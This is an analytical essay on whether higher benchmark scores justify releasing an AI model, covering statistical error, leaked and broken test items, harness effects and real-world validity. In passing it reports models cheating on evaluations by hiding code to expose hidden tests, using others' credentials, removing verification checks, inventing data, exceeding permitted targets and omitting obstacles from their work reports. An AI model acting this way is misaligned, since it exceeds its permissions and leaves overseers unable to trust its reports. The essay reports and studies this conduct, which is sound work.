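# Whether beating its predecessors on benchmarks is enough to justify deploying an AI system at scale

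## Benchmark scores, release decisions and the argument that links them

AI developers replace their systems several times a year. Before each release, the developer compares the new version with the old one on standard tests, checks it for risks, and decides whether to release it or keep testing. Suppose a new version scores higher than every earlier one on every test the company runs. The product team wants to release it this week, but the safety team, which has found nothing disqualifying, asks for another month. Whether the scores justify releasing it now depends on what the tests measure and what else the developer must assume to treat higher scores as a reason for release.

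A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The meaning of a score depends on the rule as well as the tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes two benchmarks of professional work that treat imperfect answers differently. One measure on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step assignments, gives partial credit. The main measure on Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. A score of 60% on one is therefore hard to compare with 60% on the other.

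The predecessor is the version already in use that the new system would replace, which may not be the last version the developer built. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it compared the model with GPT-6 Astra, having held back GPT-6.1 Astra, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms. A new model often beats its predecessor by a few points and costs less. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost, and 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of longer assignments in consulting, finance and design.

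An update changes more than the skills it is meant to improve. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company produces what it calls a mainline update. Engineers start from a pre-trained base model and fine-tune it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Teams test many small adjustments separately and merge them into one candidate. Because the relative weight of the signals shapes the model's behaviour, a merged candidate can differ from its predecessor in ways that none of the adjustments showed when tested alone.

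Deployment at scale means making a system available to a developer's whole user base, or to anyone who pays for it. OpenAI has two earlier stages. In research, models run in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and in internal deployment, employees use them for practical work. A model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. The final step can be quick. In April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, which ChatGPT used at the time, on a Thursday and finished the next day.

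### What a candidate passes through before release

OpenAI's 2025 account also lists the checks a candidate model went through. The company has added to them since, but the list still shows which checks could stop a launch.

Offline evaluations are what people usually mean by benchmarks. OpenAI ran each candidate on datasets for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and treated the results as a proxy for how useful the model would be. The newsletter Interconnects understands these to include public tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and similar private tests. Such evaluations can show that a candidate has lost a measured skill, but they miss faults that no dataset tests for. In April 2025 OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them.

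Expert spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", cover some of that gap. Experienced staff who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, spend time with the candidate and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. They can notice a fault that has no name yet, but a developer has to weigh their unquantified unease against a great many numerical results. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that OpenAI checked on the order of hundreds of signals. It also acknowledged that odd models are common in development, that it is hard to pin down what is wrong with them, and that delaying a launch because of a feeling seems risky.

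Safety evaluations test whether a system could do or enable harm, rather than how well it does its tasks. OpenAI described these as "blocking" tests, which a candidate model had to pass before launch. They mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user, but OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It tested for hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception too, though more to track progress than to block a launch. For models that might be at the frontier of capability, OpenAI also assessed whether a release could contribute to severe harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. It used red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its weaknesses, for frontier models and risky new product features. By this description, an ordinary update to an existing chatbot could reach all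 users without red teaming.

The last check was a small A/B test. OpenAI gave some users the candidate model and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This was the check closest to ordinary use, and technically it was already a tiny deployment. Such a test can detect that people dislike a model, but it is poorly suited to detecting harm from a model they like, or harm to so few people that it barely affects the average.

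After the problems with its GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality issues as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It has also added new kinds of test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways of checking whether a model follows the intentions and limits set by its developer and users: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. In an adversarial audit, according to HeadTopics' Japanese summary of the post, AI agents try to draw bad behaviour out of the model. These audits have found models that used another person's credentials to finish a task, removed verification checks that were in their way, or made up substitute data without telling the user. The audits can show that a behaviour is possible, but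 they don't measure how often it happens in real use, which is what a release decision most needs.

Outsiders now take part as well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work with access to the company's internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Their job is to investigate and report. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The public learns of the results mainly through a system card, the developer's own report on a model's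 tests, risks and safeguards.

### The argument in six premises

None of these checks tells a developer how much a higher benchmark score should count. Getting from "this model scores higher than its predecessors" to "release it now" takes several further claims, which people who make the argument tend to leave unstated. Written out, it runs:

1. The new model really scores higher. The lead is not chance, and it does not come from a change in how the developer ran the tests.
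2. Higher scores mean better and more dependable work on the jobs that users bring.
3. Nothing that the benchmarks leave out has become worse.
4. The predecessor was safe enough to have in use, so a better model is safe enough too.
5. What the tests show will hold among millions of users.
6. Further testing would cost more than it would prevent.

Therefore the developer should deploy the model now.

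The argument is respectable, and each premise is true of some upgrades. It may be less obvious why premises 4 and 6 are needed than why the others are. A comparison can show that one model is better than another without showing that either is good enough, so the argument needs a separate standard, and it uses the predecessor's record. A comparison also doesn't settle when to release the model. A model could be better than its predecessor, and safe, and still be worth testing for another month if the delay did little harm and the tests had a fair chance of turning up something serious.

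The safety team's position assumes that extra testing might find something and that the finding might change the decision. Meanwhile, users keep the old model, whose faults can be large. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. If that result carries over to real use, each week of delay would have left people with the more dangerous model. OpenAI also argues that real use helps it notice subtler problems, such as changes in tone or style, and another month of purely internal testing would not provide that help.

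The test of going beyond a target also produces a score, so people on either side of the dispute can trust numbers. The six premises concern only benchmarks that measure how well a system does its tasks, so a developer that cites a safety evaluation is using a second kind of evidence.

### The strong claim and the weak one

"The benchmarks support release" can mean that higher scores are enough to justify deployment, or only that they are one ground for it among several. The first, stronger claim requires all six premises to hold whenever a model beats its predecessors, without anyone having to check them case by case. Under the weaker claim, a developer who finds one premise doubtful can look for other evidence to make up for it.

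*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) offers a way to state the strong claim exactly. Take the set of all candidate systems. A benchmark assigns to each system $s$ some evidence $E(s)$, say a list of scores. The right decision about the system is $D(s)$, with values such as "release" and "test further". The benchmark is complete for the decision if there is a rule $\phi$ such that

$$D(s) = \phi(E(s)) \quad \text{for every } s,$$

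that is, if two systems with the same scores always call for the same action. Now imagine two candidates that score 90% on everything. One stays within the limits that its user sets and the other does not. If only the obedient one deserves release, no rule that sees nothing but scores can get both cases right.

A single pair like this refutes the strong claim, but it doesn't show how often a developer who trusted the scores would be wrong. That seems to depend heavily on the field. The paper replayed decisions from Tox21, a dataset on the toxicity of chemicals, and JARVIS, a database of materials, and gathered more evidence where the existing evidence didn't settle the right action. In JARVIS, 20.3% of decisions were wrong before this step and only 0.128% after it. In Tox21, where errors were already rare, the share fell from 1.19% to 0.027%. Neither field involves releasing an AI system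 to the public, so these rates don't apply to release decisions, but a developer can still ask which missing measurement would change the decision.

The research literature mostly defends some form of the weak claim. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends that developers treat scores as part of a package of evidence. For high-risk systems, it adds that passing once is not enough and that developers should test again after the model is updated or its users change. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) still considers benchmarks essential for measuring progress under controlled conditions, but argues that for a deployed system the score matters less than which claim it supports, under what conditions and on what assumptions. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) is more pessimistic, describing a "decision-maker's dilemma" in which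 leaders have to reinterpret abstract scores for the settings they oversee, without clear evidence of where the risks and the value lie. If that is right, a developer can accept the weak claim that scores are one ground among several and still face the harder problem of deciding how much weight to give them, with no idea how to do so.

No developer described here has adopted as policy the strong claim that beating predecessors on benchmarks is enough to justify deployment. The nearest case in practice is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because it had done well in evaluations and A/B tests. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting those results over the testers' judgment. Benchmarks were not the only basis for the release, since OpenAI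 had also run safety checks and considered users' reactions. In a lawsuit of November 2026, California's attorney general alleged more broadly that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety, though this is a plaintiff's accusation rather than a finding.

OpenAI's stated position since May 2025 is the weak claim, and the company has acted on it at least once, at some disadvantage to itself. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI withheld the model, which was more capable at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* called this a rare instance of a major developer pulling a release for such reasons.

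But the weak claim sets no threshold for how bad a fault must be before it outweighs a gain. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI objected to GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model told users about the work it had done. Seven weeks after the decision to hold that model back became public, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The new model's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rated it about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The two faults are at least similar in kind. OpenAI could not have decided from benchmark scores alone that one model was fit for release and the other was not.

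## Whether the gain in scores is real

Premise 1 is that the new model really scores higher. Comparing two numbers in a table isn't enough to check this, because each score is an estimate. A benchmark contains a small sample of the questions someone could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Scores also depend on what data the model was trained on, which version the developer chose to report, and what software was used with it during the test.

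### How large a lead has to be

Suppose a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly. The standard error of its score is roughly how far the score would typically move if someone drew a fresh set of similar questions:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the predecessor scores 80% on a 500-question benchmark and the new model scores 82%, the standard errors are about 1.8 and 1.7 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2.5 points. The two-point lead is therefore about 0.8 standard errors, short of the 1.96 required at the usual 95% level. If the two models were equally good, a gap of at least two points in either direction would occur about 42% of the time.

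A benchmark needs about 3,000 questions for a two-point gap to reach the 95% level. But if the true lead is exactly two points, the measured lead on 3,000 questions will fall short of that threshold about half the time. Detecting such a lead in four tests out of five takes about 6,000 questions.

This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends running both models on the same set and analysing the difference question by question. This is more precise because two models tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the luck in which questions the benchmark contains cancels out. In the example, the old model answers 400 questions correctly (80%) and the new one 410 (82%). The strength of the evidence for a real gain depends on how many questions only one of the models got right, which the two scores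 don't show. If the new model gains 15 questions that the old one missed and loses 5 that it got right, the lead is about 2.2 standard errors, which passes the test. If it gains 50 and loses 40, the lead is only about 1.1 standard errors, and the 40 lost questions may matter to users whatever happens to the average.

Miller calculates, under assumptions he considers reasonable, that even with this pairing a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. A developer with only a small benchmark can ask each question several times, which averages out the randomness in a model's answers. In one of his examples, which has 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once cut the smallest detectable lead from 13.2 points to 7.5. More repeats eventually stop helping because they don't add new questions.

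The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this, using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP was about three times as large as the formula gives, so the 9,622 questions gave about as precise a score as 1,000 independent ones would.

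Much the same problem arises when a developer counts benchmarks. If twenty benchmarks were independent and the two models equally good, the new one would win all twenty about once in a million tries, so a clean sweep would be overwhelming evidence. But benchmarks overlap in the skills they test, and a developer may run them all with the same software. If the leads on $k$ benchmarks have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, then as evidence about the model's general ability they are worth roughly

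$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent benchmarks. With twenty benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustrative figure, that comes to about 1.9. At the extreme where every lead depends on the same underlying skill, twenty wins are one win reported twenty times.

Counting benchmark wins can even favor the wrong model. Miller gives an example, with invented but unremarkable numbers, in which one model leads another on two benchmarks out of three. When he compares the models question by question and allows for clusters of related questions, the only lead he can distinguish from noise is the other model's.

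### Questions that leak and questions that are broken

Larger samples don't help if the model has already seen the answers. Developers train models on vast amounts of public text and code, which can easily include public benchmarks.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to write a fix without seeing the tests used to check it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had faults in their tests or descriptions serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. One problem's hidden tests, for example, require a function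 called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. It would therefore be hard for a model working only from the descriptions to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Near that limit, a model can gain points by using information that the descriptions leave out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled when the project had added a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about three times the lead in the example above.

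To see whether other companies' models had the same advantage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: one of its own, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three reproduced fixes or details of problem descriptions that they could only have learned in training. Gemini did so from a problem's ID number alone. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it didn't estimate how many points this added. If a new model and its predecessor have had the same exposure, both scores will rise, and the new model won't necessarily gain a lead. The comparison is less reliable when the new model was trained on later data, which contains more discussion of the benchmark.

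OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated pipeline with a researcher's final check counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers counted 249. Even if a model scoring 80.3% solved every sound task, at least 8 percentage points of its score must have come from broken ones by the first count, or 14 by the second. Some of those passes may still be good work, since a model can guess what an unclear task requires. Others may be incomplete fixes, since the engineers' main complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was that the tests checked too little to rule these out.

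A model can also fit a benchmark's style without having seen its questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. They fine-tuned models on different proportions of data from the site. Raising the proportion from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the training brought limited benefits on other tasks.

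### Choosing the version with the best score

Developers usually end up with several candidate models and have to choose one. If they choose by score, they tend to pick a model that was lucky as well as good. For $N$ candidates with measured scores $\hat{\beta}_1, \dots, \hat{\beta}_N$ and the same true ability,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat{\beta}_1, \dots, \hat{\beta}_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat{\beta}_k]$$

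as long as the scores contain any random error. The effect is not small. On the 500-question benchmark, where the standard error was 1.8 points, the best of ten equally good candidates would appear to be about 2.8 points above its true level if their errors were independent. (It would be less if all ten answered the same questions, since they would share some of their luck.) That is more than the whole lead that the product team wants to act on.

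Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To see how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. In their simulations, scores rose with the number of private versions, but the size of the effect is unclear because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

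Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped, and that any company could test as many versions as it liked if Arena had the capacity. The first point is right, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that keeps the highest of several scores is exploiting that noise. Arena's policy of April 2026 requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tested before release is identical to the one it will release. That prevents a company from switching models after the test, but it doesn't remove the luck from a score chosen for being high. Removing it would take a second test of the chosen model on fresh questions or, on Arena, with fresh votes.

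### The harness around the model

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. It can affect the score more than the model's reasoning effort setting does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's best scores with two harnesses, both published on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories instead of dropping them. With this second harness, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

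OpenAI's announcement compared the model's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run on the company's own harness, with two settings changed. The 7.8% came from the standard harness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison spread widely without that caveat, including in the outlet's own launch coverage. OpenAI had known for weeks how much those settings could raise the older model's scores. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

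OpenAI has a reasonable case for using both settings, though. ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex run with them on, so a test without them measures a product that nobody uses. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies and now publishes both results. For a release decision, the developer would do best to test the old and new models in the harness that users will get. It can't give only the new model the better harness and credit the model with the whole difference. On the Standard harness the lead was 62.7% to 7.8%, which is a very large gain, but 55 points rather than 92.

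Smaller changes also make older and newer scores incomparable. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores improved significantly, so the group re-ran key models and dropped the older results from its default chart. A developer who tested the predecessor a year ago and the new model this week likewise has to re-run the predecessor on the current harness before comparing the two.

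### Cheating on the task

Models can also score points by getting around a task instead of doing it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, saw GPT-5.6 Sol do this in June 2026 while trying to measure the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

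The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest of the three figures is more than twenty times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced this set of tasks in January, only 31 of the 228 were eight hours or longer. METR, an experienced outside tester, considers none of the three figures robust, so it relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI. From these it judged that the model was not far ahead of the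 state of the art.

Counting cheating as failure is the sensible default for a developer deciding on a release, since users want the work done. But this only works when someone detects the cheating, so a new model that cheats more skilfully than its predecessor would seem to have improved.

### Gains that hold up on new questions

These problems don't show that the gains are illusory, partly because some gains are too large for broken tasks alone to explain. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores rose by 57 points in eight months. Even if the engineers' higher count of broken tasks is right, and every one of those tasks went from a fail to a pass, they could account for only 34 points. At least 23 points would have to come from tasks that the audit didn't find broken, although leaked answers could account for some of those points. Outsiders can also reproduce some results. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS),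 a research non-profit, says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it checked its own setup for the benchmark by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. That supports OpenAI's measurements, though it doesn't address the flaws in the tasks.

The most direct check is to write new questions. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, but both models' training data might have included those vulnerabilities. OpenAI therefore built a new version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The drop could mean that the earlier scores were inflated or simply that the new version is harder. But Astra's lead grew from 21.5 points to 33.5, which would be strange if leaked answers had produced it. OpenAI built and ran the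 new test itself, so an outside replication would strengthen the evidence.

Another check is to compare scores on corrected questions. In June 2026, Epoch AI reissued a set of very hard mathematics problems as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. On this set, OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra and 83.0% for Sol. With only 43 problems, the lead is about 2.4 standard errors by the simple formula, though that formula is rough when there are so few questions and scores are so close to 100%. This is still considerably better evidence than a two-point lead on 500 questions.

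Premise 1 is therefore often true, especially for big jumps between generations. It is weakest for routine updates, where the lead is a few points and any one of these effects could be as large as the lead.

### What to ask when a model leads everywhere

In its launch table, for example, GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol on every row where both have a score, more than thirty in all. Nine of those leads are under two points, and the table gives neither error bars nor the number of questions. A reader would want both, along with the question-by-question results for the closest rows. Several rows are also closely related, including two versions of one coding benchmark and three generations of ARC-AGI puzzles, so the number of rows overstates the number of separate findings.

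The conditions of each test matter as much. OpenAI's table gives the highest scores at any effort setting, which is another way of choosing the best result. On ARC-AGI-3, the 99.9% came from the third-highest setting, while the highest setting scored 98.6%, and a user may get neither score. A reader should ask whether both models ran with the same harness and settings, how the developer scored cheating, how many candidates it tried, and whether anyone has retested the winning model on questions written after its training ended.

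The choice of benchmarks can also make a model look better than its predecessor when it isn't. If a company ran forty independent benchmarks on two equally good models, it would expect the newer one to score higher on about twenty, and it could publish only those. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but it built the tests behind at least seven rows of its table. Astra's smallest lead on a capability test, 0.3 points, is on an index compiled by an outside firm, Artificial Analysis. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, the table has no score for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by almost eight points.

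Leaving a benchmark out can be the right decision, as with SWE-bench Verified, but readers can judge that case only because OpenAI published its reasons. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently. A developer could apply the same rule to its own releases by naming its benchmarks before testing a new model and then reporting its scores on all of them.

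## Whether higher scores mean better real-world work

A real lead matters to users only if the tests measure something they need. Premise 2 is that higher scores mean better and more dependable work on the jobs users bring. Quality and dependability need separate treatment, because a model can do better on average and still fail unpredictably.

Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Nobody can measure mathematical reasoning directly, as they can a person's height, so researchers infer it from answers to questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two traditional checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely tied to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant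 validity). The simplest model behind these checks writes the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the score, such as luck or familiarity with the benchmark's style. An upgrade that raises $\theta$ should help users, but if it raises only $\varepsilon$, the score is all that improves.

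Overlap between benchmarks weakened twenty wins as statistical evidence, but here it is a good sign because it suggests that the tests measure a shared underlying ability. It doesn't show that users need that ability. Scores on twenty benchmarks made up of complete, clearly worded questions could agree with one another even if the models did badly on the vague, incomplete questions that people send. Checking this requires comparing scores with results outside the benchmarks.

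A benchmark can also exaggerate how well models work and still rank them correctly. If every model did half as well in practice as in tests, the higher scorer would be the better choice. A developer comparing a new model with its predecessor therefore needs to know whether the new one also does better in practice. Most studies have instead measured the gap between a model's score and its results in practice. That gap has several causes, and a better model may remove only some of them.

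### Tasks that arrive ready to solve

Benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real ones. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences by keyword, then with an AI model, and then by hand. Twenty-nine specialists answered 21 questions about each benchmark, including what it claimed to measure, its tasks and its scoring. When a second specialist reviewed 46 of the papers, the two agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the review's percentages are approximate.

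Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks that researchers had constructed for them. Questions borrowed from human exams can also be unrepresentative. AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on it wouldn't predict how well a model handles awkward numbers. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to, and only 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

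Given these findings, anyone who cites a benchmark score should have to show that it reflects the ability it is meant to measure, because often nobody has checked. An unchecked benchmark isn't necessarily misleading, though. The review also stops at 2024, and developers now report results on longer professional assignments such as those in GDPval.

A typical medical test question presents a finished case, with the relevant symptoms already picked out and described in medical terms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's own account and such a case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by asking questions, which is a large part of diagnosis. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A high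 score on finished cases therefore doesn't show that a model can ask the questions needed to produce one.

The main thing that benchmarks for AI research leave out is the choice of what to try. Many give an agent a number to improve, such as the accuracy of a small model after training, and a program scores the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the rest of the job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and hardware for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

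The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had not expected it. Yet the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents dropped these ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both could ask an AI reviewer for feedback, and it never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing course. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

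Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred approaches. But the experiment does show fairly clearly that these agents could do work that a program can score and lacked judgment about which idea deserved more effort. When the researchers repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, they saw nearly all the same failures. Claude Opus 5 has since succeeded Opus 4.8, and the researchers plan to test it on a larger set of papers, along with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

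### Code that passes the tests and fails review

Automatic scoring can also give credit for work that a professional would not accept. METR (2026) studied this on SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug reports discussed earlier. Four maintainers of three software projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models. Most of the fixes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers said whether they would accept each fix, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

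Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24.2 percentage points below their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7.

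Some of the rejected fixes were just verbose or didn't follow the project's style, but others broke different parts of the software or failed to fix the bug. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's hardest problems had found tests that rejected correct fixes, so the benchmark can be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others.

METR doesn't treat the 24 points as a limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a fix after review, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. But the reviewers ignored the usual requirement to supply tests with a fix, which helped the models. The result is best read as measuring how much work a "solved" task still leaves for someone else. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced.

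### What people do with the answers

Users can miss the right answer even when the model they are using could give it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, decided what care they needed and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

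When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

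The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message lacked some necessary details. Users then had to choose among the models' suggestions, only 34% of which were correct, and only 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct. The models could also be inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

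Ordinary benchmarks would not have predicted these failures. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a condition where its users scored below 20%. The researchers also repeated the trial with an AI model playing the patient, which can make a benchmark more realistic without recruiting people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and the scenarios where they did poorly did not match the ones where people did poorly.

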